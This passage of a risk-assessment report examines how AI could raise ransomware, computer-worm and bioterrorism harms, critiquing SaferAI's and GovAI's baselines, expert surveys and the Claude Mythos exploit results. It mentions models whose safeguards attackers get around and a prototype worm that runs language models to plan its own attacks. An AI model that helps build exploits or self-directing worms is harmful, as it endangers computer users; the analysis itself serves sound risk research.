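Correcting the arithmetic would not solve this problem, because attackers' failures go mostly unrecorded. Gangs publicise their successes, and companies can report only the attacks they detect. A count of successes equals the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, but it doesn't determine either one separately. A group that succeeds 35 times a year might have made 350 attempts with a 10% chance each, or 700 with a 5% chance.

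The baseline harm is the same either way, but the marginal risk is not. Suppose AI adds five percentage points to the chance of success:

| | Starting at 10% | Starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 350 | 700 |
| Successes without AI | 35 | 35 |
| Chance of success with AI | 15% | 10% |
| Successes with AI | 52.5 | 70 |
| Multiplier | 1.5 | 2 |

The same expert judgement about AI leads to an estimate of twice as many extra attacks in the second case. SaferAI asked experts to estimate a new probability. The problem disappears if they instead estimate a ratio, such as "1.5 times as many successes".

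### Successes per affiliate or per person

The second method also depends on what "three or four successes" refers to. SaferAI's main sources were these:

| Record | Successes a year | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit: 2,500 victims in four years, 190 affiliates | About 3 | Affiliate |
| RansomHub, another operator: 88 attacks a month, an assumed 190 affiliates | About 6 | Affiliate |
| LockBit in early 2025: 110 attacks in four months, 75 affiliates | 4 to 5 | Affiliate |
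| Two convicted LockBit affiliates: at least 12 attacks each, over three and two years | At least 4 and 6 | Person |

Three of the four rates are per affiliate. Elsewhere, the appendix defines an affiliate as a group of about ten people, but SaferAI multiplies the rates by ten, as if each affiliate were one person. If an affiliate is a group, the multiplication is a mistake, and 3.5 successes a year at a 10% success rate would mean 35 attempts instead of 350.

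The truth probably lies between the two, since some affiliates are groups and others work alone. SaferAI assumes elsewhere that the 700 affiliates comprise about 3,000 people, or 4.3 each. On that assumption, 3.5 successes per affiliate is about 0.8 per person, or eight for a group of ten, which would take about 80 attempts at a 10% success rate. The only direct evidence for a per-person rate is the convictions of two men. Prosecutors may find it easier to build a case against a prolific attacker, so these convictions are weak evidence about the average.

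The final baseline of 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate implies 12.8 successes per group. This is between the 3.5 successes implied by one reading and the 35 implied by the other, so the compromise at 200 happened to make the error smaller.

The security industry's counts of ransomware attempts don't help here, because they measure something else. Firewall Times reports 493 million attempts in 2022. SaferAI divided this by the 3,000 people in its model, which gave about 160,000 attempts per person a year, compared with the 20 its own baseline implies. It called this incredibly high and suggested that such sources may count every phishing email or every scan of a website. An assessor could use either definition of an attempt, but the number of attempts and the success rate have to come from the same source.

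### Checking the total against claimed victims

Victim counts offer a better test. The appendix cites 600 to 800 attacks claimed by gangs each month, and about 2,500 attacks in the first quarter of 2025. These figures suggest 7,200 to 10,000 attacks a year worldwide. Multiplying SaferAI's four shares gives 1.5%, so between about 110 and 155 of these attacks should fit the small-firm scenario. The baseline of 10 groups with 12.8 successes each gives 128, which is within that range.

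That is a good match, although it does not test the four shares, which appear on both sides of the comparison. The separate parts fit less well. If an affiliate succeeds three to six times a year, it would take between 1,200 and 3,300 affiliates, not 700, to produce that many victims. SaferAI may therefore have too few groups and too many successes for each, with the two errors roughly cancelling. (Groups of ten may succeed more often than people working alone, which would narrow the gap.)

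The errors cancel in the baseline total but may not cancel in the uplift. If an expert sees a baseline of 10 groups and thinks AI would add two more, the increase is 20%. If the true baseline is 30 groups, adding two is an increase of 7%.

Claimed victims are not a complete count either. Gangs name companies to pressure them, so a firm that pays at once may never be listed, and gangs have an incentive to exaggerate. Surveys give much higher figures. SaferAI cites a Sophos finding that about 57% of small and medium firms were hit by ransomware in a year. The world has at least tens of millions of such firms, so this figure, taken literally, would mean more than five million victims a year. Respondents probably included attacks that their defences blocked, and the surveyed firms, which have at least 100 employees, are larger than most. The sources differ so much that the choice between them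 changes the estimate far more than any plausible effect of AI would.

### Success rates and the test with false estimates

Since records of failed attacks are so scarce, SaferAI built the 6.4% from nine steps, each of which must succeed:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Mapping the network | 85% |
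| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Gathering data | 90% |
| Keeping contact with the malware | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |

These compound, as the shares of affiliates do. If every step were a tenth more likely to succeed than SaferAI estimates, the overall chance of success would be 15%.

The evidence for individual steps is thin. For the step where attackers move between machines, SaferAI cites a report by the security company Barracuda that 44% of ransomware attacks were spotted at that stage. The figure describes where Barracuda's tools noticed attacks. To turn it into a failure rate, SaferAI would also need to know how many attacks reached that stage and how many went unnoticed.

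The test in which Murray and colleagues falsified three estimates shows how little such statistics constrain the answer. For running malicious code, the genuine estimate was 50%, and its rationale included Barracuda's finding that 6% of its alerts concerned suspicious scripts. The false estimate was 85%, with the same 6% given as evidence that scripts are hard to detect.

The reviewer objected to three values, but he knew in advance that some might be false, and two of his objections were mild. He called the 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. He also found 90% a little high for gaining administrator rights, where the original was 70%. He more clearly rejected the third change, which cut the chance of gathering data from 90% to 25%. So one forewarned specialist noticed errors of 20 points or more in the probabilities of attack steps. The test did not cover the number of groups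 or attempts, where the records are weakest and a twofold or threefold error would be harder to spot.

### What an attack costs

SaferAI estimates damage by adding $165,000 in ransom to $650,000 in recovery costs. The ransom figure starts from an average payment of $106,000 by firms of this size in Sophos's 2025 survey. SaferAI treats this average as a median and multiplies it by the ratio of mean to median demands from an earlier survey, which gives about $550,000. It then assumes that 30% of victims pay, which reduces the figure to $165,000.

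Payments to LockBit itself were much lower. American victims paid $91 million in about 1,700 attacks between January 2020 and May 2023, or $53,000 per attack. The appendix, citing the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, gives LockBit's average as about $30,000 for 2024 and $5,000 for 2025. These averages may not be comparable with the $53,000, which includes victims who paid nothing. Even so, the ransom estimate for what SaferAI calls a representative gang could differ tenfold depending on the year of the data.

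Recovery costs make up 80% of the damage, and the estimate of them is just as unstable. Sophos put them at $638,000 in 2025 for firms with 100 to 250 employees. The year before, its figure for firms with $10–50 million in revenue was $1.5 million, which would have doubled the total damage per attack. Sophos also asked companies about their most significant ransomware attack, so multiplying that cost by a count of all successful attacks overstates the harm. An average from newspaper reports has the same bias toward severe attacks.

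SaferAI made two checks of its own. The baseline implies ransom income of $2.1 million per group, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible for a skilled criminal. Scaled up from the scenario's 100 people to all 3,000, it implies worldwide ransom payments of about $600 million, compared with Chainalysis's figure of $813 million for 2024. These checks suggest that the baseline is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten. They can't reliably detect an error of a factor of two, and they don't test recovery costs, which are most of the total.

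### How much AI adds

To estimate uplift, SaferAI used results from Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. SaferAI showed experts a task and asked what each factor would be if an AI model could solve that task but nothing harder. Experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. A simulation then drew values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of total harm.

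Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, and only nine of the 43 specialists SaferAI approached took part. They gave estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

On the one scenario that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total harm, in places more than ten times as large. The humans also disagreed most with each other about quantities. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the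 baseline.

The appendix gives the simulated experts' values for the small-firm scenario with the best AI of October 2025. Multiplying the most likely values, as SaferAI did for the baseline, shows where the uplift comes from:

| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 1.1 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | 1.1 |
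| Yearly harm | $104 million | $246 million | 2.4 |

More than half of this uplift, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from a four-percentage-point increase in the success rate. The effect of that increase depends on the starting rate, which is uncertain. With a baseline of 3.2%, it would multiply successes by 2.25 instead of 1.6.

In SaferAI's simulation, the most likely total with AI is $103 million, within a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. Its closeness to the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI adds nothing, because the simulated figure is the peak of a distribution and the baseline is a simple product. For a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the peak rises to $196 million. This near doubling is a valid comparison because both figures are peaks of simulated distributions.

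An earlier pilot was similarly sensitive to the baseline. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about one step, the creation of working malware. Forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The specialists raised it to 30–35% with help from the models of the time and to 40–65% with help from a model that could solve Cybench's hardest tasks. An increase of five to ten percentage points multiplies a 25% baseline by 1.2 to 1.4, but would multiply a 15% baseline by 1.3 to 1.7. Only seven people answered every question, and the team discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the questions.

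Across the nine scenarios, amateur phishing had the largest uplift from the AI of late 2025. Expected harm fell in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. SaferAI gives two reasons. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which, as a side effect of the method, lowers the mean even when the best guess stays the same. With SaferAI's formula for the mean, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, a best guess of 10 attackers gives a mean of 13.5 when the limits are 1 and 40, but 10 when they are 5 and 15, a fall of 26%.

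### Attacks that do not yet occur

SaferAI paired small-target and large-target scenarios for both ransomware and sabotage to see whether AI would let attackers move on to bigger targets. For ransomware, it found no clear sign of this. The number of groups attacking small firms grew, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For sabotage, the number of attackers targeting large utilities increased more than the number targeting small ones, mainly at the highest level of AI capability.

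Both pairs involve attackers who could already strike the larger target. When no attackers of a given type have tried, the baseline is zero and the multiplier doesn't work. SaferAI's example is amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant.

However, a zero in the record may not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose amateurs make 1,000 attempts a year on such plants, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success. On average, one attempt would succeed every ten years. Any five-year period would have a 61% chance of no successes, so if operators never noticed or reported the failures, the record for that period would probably be empty. If AI then raised the chance of success to one in 500, an average of two attacks a year would succeed. An assessor who knew only about the successes would regard these attacks as unprecedented, even though the failed attempts would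 have provided an ordinary baseline to multiply.

Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to estimate because nobody has described them well enough. Murray and colleagues give the example of an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI-driven worm. They accepted a bias towards familiar scenarios because they thought novel ones would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That argument is weaker for longer forecasts, or if AI improves faster than expected.

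### The case for publishing the numbers

SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Besides the problems in the baseline, it notes that its risk models leave out any response by defenders, assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, and may miss rare but extremely costly attacks. Showing reviewers a finished baseline may also have drawn their estimates towards it.

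SaferAI published the numbers anyway, arguing that they let experts identify where they disagree. The appendix supports this argument because it shows both the unsourced one-third share and the confusion between affiliates and people, which a statement that AI "significantly" increases ransomware risk would have hidden. Anyone with better data can correct either and recalculate the total. The danger is that the $102 million figure will circulate without the appendix, as the large fraud estimates have circulated without theirs.

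Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times more damage and yearly harm does not change, the model needs revision. They predict a substantial rise in double-extortion attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the rise would be large enough for security companies to notice.

Smaller effects would be hard to detect. Worldwide ransom payments fell by 36% in 2024, while the number of active groups rose by 40%, and changes of that size could mask an uplift of 20% or 30%. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that AI capabilities and attack rates change together, so even a clear rise in attacks would not show how much of it any one model had caused.

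## Computer worms from 1998 to 2023 as a guide to AI-enabled worms

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. Major worms are so rare that one attack can account for most of the losses on record, whereas ransomware gangs name thousands of victims a year. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, use past worms to estimate how much harm AI would add if it made the hardest part of building a worm much easier. They focus on data-damaging worms, which encrypt, wipe or corrupt files.

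### From lone hackers to states

Their list comes from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who collected public reports of large cyberattacks from 1998 to 2023. To qualify, an attack had to hit a significant number of companies, and some public source had to put the damage above $800 million. Seventeen worms meet both conditions:

| Years | Major worms | Data-damaging | Who released them |
|---|---|---|---|
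| 1999–2004 | 13 | 2 | Individuals (three, and probably five more), one hacker group, four unknown |
| 2005–2008 | 2 | 0 | Criminal groups |
| 2009–2016 | 0 | 0 | |
| 2017 | 2 | 2 | North Korea and Russia |
| 2018–2023 | 0 | 0 | |

In the early years, one person could write a major worm in a few weeks. ILOVEYOU took about two person-weeks to write and infected some 50 million computers in 2000. Its author apparently released it to prove his skill. Most early worms clogged networks or sent spam but left files intact.

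The two worms of 2017 reached fewer machines but did more lasting harm. WannaCry, which North Korea apparently released to raise money, encrypted files on about 230,000 computers and demanded a ransom. Russia used NotPetya to make computers in Ukraine unusable, but the worm also spread to foreign companies with Ukrainian offices and infected about 670,000 machines in all.

Better defences explain much of the decline. Microsoft began regular security updates in 2003 in response to major worms, and a change to the default settings of Windows XP the next year raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Most early worms travelled by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's new filter was blocking over 90% of spam. Halstead and Righetti also cite a study which found that the average effort behind malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018.

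Seventeen worms in 25 years is an average of about two every three years, but that average doesn't show how the rate changed. There were more than two worms a year in the early 2000s and only one every seven or eight years since 2009.

The size of the drift also depends on the reference class. The rate of major worms fell by a factor of 16 between 1999–2004 and 2009–2023. The rate of data-damaging worms fell by a factor of only 2.5, from two in six years to two in 15, and with so few attacks, that drop could be due to chance.

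The list may exaggerate the decline, because a worm qualifies only if somebody claimed it did enough damage. If consultants inflated damage tenfold in 2003 but not in 2015, a worm that did $100 million of damage would make the list in 2003 and miss it in 2015. There is reason to think this bias changed over time, although Halstead and Righetti write that they found none. Their own appendix traces many of the largest figures from before 2005 to one security firm, Mi2g, whose methods critics considered unreliable. The infection counts are better evidence that the decline is real. Several early worms reached millions of computers, and security companies would hardly have overlooked a later worm of that size.

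### Why rare exploits look like the bottleneck

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it affects more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. They argue that making an elite exploit is much harder than all the other work on a data-damaging worm combined.

Their best evidence is the leak of several such exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, one of which had taken its analysts nearly a year. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017. WannaCry followed in May and NotPetya in June, both built on the leaked code. No other worm since 2009 has made the list. Prices support the same conclusion, since brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, while the component that encrypts a victim's files sells for about $1,000.

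The leak is also evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Once the exploits were public, anyone could download them, yet only states turned them into major worms. Halstead and Righetti suggest that individuals couldn't finish the remaining work in the few months before most users had installed Microsoft's fix. If so, an AI system that supplied exploits but no other help would enable fewer attacks than the bottleneck argument implies. But they expect that an AI good at supplying exploits would probably also be good at turning them into worms.

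It is also unclear what the leak changed for North Korea and Russia. North Korea may have been unable to make such exploits, or it may have had some and preferred to save them for espionage. Russia could probably make its own. Elite exploits were scarce either way, whether because a state lacked the skill to make them or because it was reluctant to use them up.

Halstead and Righetti get more out of the old record by splitting the base rate into two parts: whether anyone would release a data-damaging worm if they could, and whether they could. Defences have changed the second far more than the first. The table gives the median estimates of the two authors, the cybersecurity experts they surveyed and a group of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), in that order:

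| Attackers | At least one would be willing within a year | A given one could develop an elite exploit within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur individuals | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Professional individuals | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
| Teams of ten | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| State teams of 100 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
| State teams of 1,000 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

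The people most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. By helping them build worms, AI could sharply raise the risk even if nobody's motives change.

The worms of 1998 to 2005 support the high willingness figures for individuals, although most of those worms didn't destroy data, and someone who would release a nuisance worm might not be willing to wipe hospital computers. But an estimated 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers work alone, and only one of them would need to be willing. For groups and states, there are very few relevant cases, and the estimates of willingness range from 3% to 90%. One case is Conficker, a 2008 worm whose criminal creators infected about 10 million computers but never used it for a major attack because it had drawn too much attention.

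### What the two attacks of 2017 cost

Johansmeyer's data put the damage from SoBig (2003) at $65 billion and from MyDoom (2004) at $67 billion. No published calculation supports either figure. At a congressional hearing in November 2003, speakers and sources gave figures for SoBig ranging from $500 million to $30 billion. One source attributes over $1 billion of damage to the Melissa worm of 1999, but the worm's author admitted to "over $80 million" in his plea agreement.

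When sources disagree, Johansmeyer uses the highest figure. This is a cautious choice for his purpose, which is to show that cyber risk is lower than many people claim even on the highest estimates. But if an assessor uses his figures as a baseline and multiplies them by an uplift factor, the same choice biases the resulting risk estimate upward.

Mi2g used a private model and had a commercial interest in headlines. Its data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of several hundred American organisations found 1.6-fold growth over the same years. Applying the survey's growth to mi2g's 1999 figure gives about $4 billion for 2003 instead of $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if pre-2005 damage figures were at least ten times too high, and they base their own estimates on the attacks of 2017.

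Halstead and Righetti found one academic study of NotPetya's losses with a published method. Crosignani and colleagues counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies the worm hit directly. They compared those companies' customers with similar firms and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion, for a total of $9.1 billion. Competitors may have gained some of what these companies lost, in which case the total overstates the harm to society. The study also left out Ukraine, which had three-quarters of the infections, and correcting for this raises the total to about $17 billion. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

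The estimate for WannaCry is weaker. An upper bound of about $4 billion assumes that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. Scaling up from a study of English hospitals gives about $1 billion, but this relies on assumptions that Halstead and Righetti call highly subjective. Even for the English health service, one of the best-known victims, published estimates range from £5.9 million to £92 million. If the worm did proportionate damage across the world economy, those figures would imply global losses of $4.4 billion and $68 billion.

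### Two attacks and one average

From these estimates, Halstead and Righetti calculate a base rate of about 13% a year for data-damaging worms (two between 2009 and 2025) and an average cost of about $0.7 billion a year ($11 billion over 16 years), which they round to the order of $1 billion.

NotPetya accounts for $10 billion of the $11 billion, so the average is largely an estimate of what one worm cost:

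| Version of the record, 2009–2025 | Average loss a year |
|---|---|
| WannaCry $1 billion, NotPetya $10 billion | $0.7 billion |
| NotPetya at $2.6 billion | $0.2 billion |
| WannaCry at $4 billion, NotPetya at $17 billion | $1.3 billion |
| No NotPetya | $0.06 billion |
| One additional worm costing $100 billion | $6.9 billion |

Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that the few largest events make up most of the total. This is especially likely for worms because they spread exponentially, so a few more hours can multiply the damage. An average from a short record therefore tends to be too low, or far too high if the record happens to include a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion worm. This alone adds $1 billion to the expected yearly loss, more than the historical average, but there is an 85% chance that a 16-year record would contain no such attack.

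The 13% estimate is no more reliable. Even if the two attacks were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one attack every 66 years to one every two years. They weren't independent, since both used the same leak. It may be more accurate to count a single event, the publication of a state's exploits, which two other states then used. In that case, the 13% mostly measures how often intelligence agencies lose control of their tools, which is little help in estimating how often individuals would attack if AI gave them tools of their own.

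### How much worse 2017 could have been

When the record is this short, an assessor can ask what nearly happened. In *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*, Woo (2021) argues that although actuaries treat past losses as fixed, history is "just one realization of what might have happened". He starts with a real event, identifies the chance details that limited the harm, changes them and estimates the new loss. A version with a worse outcome is called a downward counterfactual. *Reimagining History* (2017), from the London insurance market Lloyd's, gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident with the wind blowing onshore. According to *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, people seldom consider such cases because they give too much weight to the outcome that occurred and because the exercise takes effort.

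WannaCry suits the method well. Each copy of the worm checked whether a certain web address was live and, if it was, did not encrypt the machine. It isn't clear why the programmers included this check. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher registered the address for a small fee, and the damage slowed dramatically. Infections had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. Halstead and Righetti extend that trend, starting from $2 billion of damage:

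| Extra hours of spread | Infected computers | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | $2 billion |
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion |

They consider the largest figures far too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and as defenders disconnect their networks. Damage also isn't proportional to the number of infections, because a company may have to close when only a tenth of its computers are down. The table also changes two facts at once, by removing the kill switch and by assuming that nobody had installed the fix Microsoft had released two months earlier.

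Halstead and Righetti's other methods give a wide range of estimates. If NotPetya had cost every country 0.5% of GDP, the total would have been $408 billion. They estimate that replacing 5% of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would cost $25 billion, but those inputs multiply to $50 billion. In Lloyd's 2019 scenarios, a worm infects 30 to 73 million computers and causes $85 billion to $193 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case version of either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. They treat $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a worm today because newer versions of Windows resist such attacks better.

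To include the $100 billion in a baseline, an assessor also needs the probability of that much damage. If WannaCry had a one in ten chance of running uninterrupted and causing it, the worm's expected cost was about $11 billion, and the yearly average since 2009 would rise from $0.7 billion to $1.3 billion. With a one in two chance, the average would be $3.8 billion. The record gives no basis for choosing between these probabilities.

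A search limited to worse outcomes can only raise the estimate, because it leaves out the better ones. For example, the researcher might have found the address within an hour, or the Shadow Brokers might never have obtained the exploits. Downward counterfactuals are therefore better for finding out how bad an attack could be than for estimating an average, which has to include better outcomes too.

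The same approach also includes attacks that are not on the list of 17 worms. A month after the leak, someone released EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the agency's tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It carried nothing destructive, and its author shut it down within weeks after the press noticed it. In 2021, Chinese state hackers attacked tens of thousands of organisations through flaws in Microsoft's email server. Microsoft judged that a worm could have used the same flaws. Both cases are evidence of how often a major worm is possible.

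### What the survey adds

Halstead and Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed specialists. They invited 33 people and paid them about $700 each on average. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts replied in July and August 2025. The same 13 superforecasters replied to a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026, but only four experts did. Participants read a 16-page summary of the research that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, and there was no group discussion. The experts were people Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts.

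Participants compared two versions of 2026. In the baseline, AI did not improve any further. The uplift scenario assumed a study showing that the best AI models let 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, develop elite exploits in three months. It also assumed that anyone could download those models and that they had no safeguards. The median answers were:

| Forecast for 2026 | Group | Baseline | With uplift | Ratio |
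|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | Experts | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| | Superforecasters | About 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms | Experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| | Superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

The ratios agree fairly well, but the baselines differ, even within each group. Halstead and Righetti use the answers about a $10 billion worm to infer an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the superforecasters, close to the historical average. When they asked the same people about total damage, the baselines were six and ten times higher. Damage from smaller worms is unlikely to explain the difference, and Halstead and Righetti find the higher baselines implausible.

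Tiny probabilities of extreme damage probably explain part of the gap. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026, which alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected loss. People find it hard to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, and here that difference could change the expected loss by up to $9 billion a year, more than ten times the historical average.

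The estimate of marginal risk then depends on the baseline. AI would add $52 billion a year based on the experts' total damage figures, but about $2.4 billion if their ratio of 4.5 is applied to the historical $0.7 billion. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which multiplies ability, willingness and damage and counts only the first major attack, gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. They put more weight on the lower figures, which seems right for the baseline. But the historical average may be too low for the reasons the counterfactuals suggest, so the added damage could be well above $2.4 billion.

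The model assumes that everyone in a class of attackers is equally capable, but the uplift scenario makes a quarter of moderately skilled hackers capable, or 2,500 to 25,000 people. How many of them would have to be willing matters a great deal, and Halstead and Righetti say that in hindsight they would have modelled the number of attackers separately.

### Claude Mythos and the forecast dates

Forecasters in the first wave also estimated when AI would reach the capability in the uplift scenario. The report's summary gives median estimates of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while its main text gives 2032 and 2030. The forecasts were less than a year old when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026.

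Until then, AI models had been much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times. Mythos also found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser.

Halstead and Righetti don't think Mythos has met their bar. Anthropic initially gave it only to about 150 vetted organisations that defend software, and none of the exploits it had demonstrated met all their criteria for an elite exploit. The results also came from expert teams with large budgets, while the bar concerns moderately skilled hackers. But they can't rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would meet the bar, and they call the survey's dates conservative.

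The loss data alone does not show this change. The list has no major worm after 2017, and adding another quiet year slightly lowers the base rate, even if AI models have become more capable in the meantime. Mythos also makes the survey's baseline out of date. "No further improvements in AI" meant the models of 2025, so anyone applying the ratios to a new model in late 2026 would credit it with help that attackers may already be able to get elsewhere.

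### A worm that plans its own attacks

Halstead and Righetti exclude worms that use AI to change their own code after release, though they mention such worms as a possible way around the exploit bottleneck. In June 2026, a University of Toronto team led by Nicolas Papernot described a related prototype in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). The worm runs openly available language models on computers it has taken over and uses them to devise a separate attack strategy for each new target. The prototype spread across a test network without human help, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026).

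Past worms are a weaker guide to an AI-enabled worm that can look for any known flaw. WannaCry relied on one exploit, so one fix could stop it, but fixing a single flaw won't halt a worm that can look for others. Such a worm also doesn't need a rare exploit, and the long gap between major worms after 2008 is reassuring only if rare exploits remain necessary.

AI-enabled worms don't break completely with earlier ones. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* reports that the team built the prototype in an isolated virtual environment. Success there doesn't establish how it would fare against companies that monitor their networks and cut off infected machines. Language models also need substantial computing power, which many office computers lack. Installing software updates promptly still helps, because known flaws usually have fixes.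 Some earlier worms were also somewhat flexible. Nimda spread in 2001 through email, websites and shared drives, and Conficker's code changed after its release.

The history of worms is therefore still useful for judging who would release one and why. It is a poor guide to how many people could build an adaptive worm or how far it would spread. Tests against realistic defences are more relevant to those questions than another average of past losses. The GovAI survey doesn't answer them either, because its uplift scenario is about elite exploits. An assessor who applied its results to all AI-enabled worms would leave out adaptive ones.

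### Emergency fixes and the losses that did not happen

AI also helps defenders find flaws and write fixes, but loss data barely reflects defenders' successes. One example, from before the current AI models, is the response to the 2021 flaws in Microsoft's email server. According to Halstead and Righetti, 80% of servers had the fix ten days after Microsoft released it, and more than 92% had it after 23 days. They think this was probably faster than average because attackers were already using the flaws.

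The response soon left few servers for a worm to infect, although it did not stop hackers from attacking tens of thousands of organisations. No major worm followed, so Johansmeyer's list has no entry for 2021. Nobody can tell from the list whether the quick response prevented a worm or no one was planning to release one.

A complete success would leave even less trace. Suppose an audit with AI tools finds a critical flaw in software that most websites use, the developers release an emergency fix, and website owners install it before anyone can launch a mass attack. There would be no victim count and no damage estimate to compare with the $800 million threshold, so the loss data would contain a zero. The cost of the response, such as overnight work by engineers and hours of restricted access, would be spread across thousands of organisations that have no reason to report it. If the response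 prevented a 10% chance of a $10 billion loss, it was worth $1 billion, which is more than the average annual damage from worms since 2009.

To judge how close the attack came, an assessor would need to know how serious the flaw was and how quickly users installed the fix. A record of losses contains neither, so that zero does not show that such flaws are harmless or that defenders will always be quick enough.

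## Bioterrorism records and the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker

The worm record since 2009 contains two attacks, but there are no known cases of an epidemic started on purpose by one person or a few people. Catalogues of bioterrorism, some of them long, consist mostly of hoaxes, poisonings and failed plots. An assessor therefore has to estimate the baseline risk of a deliberate epidemic mostly from other evidence. In the most detailed public attempt, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the chance of such an epidemic at about 0.15% a year now and about 1% if AI passes certain tests.

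### What the catalogues count

The Global Terrorism Database is a general list of terrorist attacks drawn from media reports. Tin and colleagues analysed its biological entries in 2022 and counted 33 attacks between 1970 and 2019, a figure that *From pandemics to preparedness* repeats. The attacks killed nine people, five of them in the anthrax letters of 2001. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. The database includes failed attacks but omits threats, conspiracies and planning. The perpetrators had to be "out the door", as *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020* puts it. The database also omits violence by states.

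POICN is a more specialised database of events in which non-state groups or individuals pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Pick Your POICN*, the article that introduced it, lists 517 events from 1990 to 2017. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, now publishes a database with much the same scope. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events in it up to June 2024, including abandoned plots and plots that police interrupted. About 22% of the events involve a biological agent, and only 28 are biological attacks or attempts. All of those since 2011 have used toxins, poisons made by living things that can't spread from person to person.

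The third source, Carus's *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998, last revised in 2001), is a set of case histories covering the twentieth century. Carus researched 269 alleged cases and confirmed 180. Of the 180, 137 were threats or hoaxes. Someone used a biological agent in 21, and in 16 of those the motive was criminal, such as murder or revenge. Carus also examined 20 allegations of covert use by governments and found compelling evidence for 11, which he did not count in the 180.

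| Catalogue | Period | Biological cases | Also includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | 1970–2019 | 33 attacks | Failed attacks | Threats, plots, states |
| START's database | 1990–2024 | About 132 events, 28 of them attacks or attempts | Abandoned and interrupted plots | States, most purely criminal cases |
| Carus | 1900–2000 | 180 confirmed, 21 of them uses | Hoaxes, threats, mere interest | Covert state cases (listed separately) |

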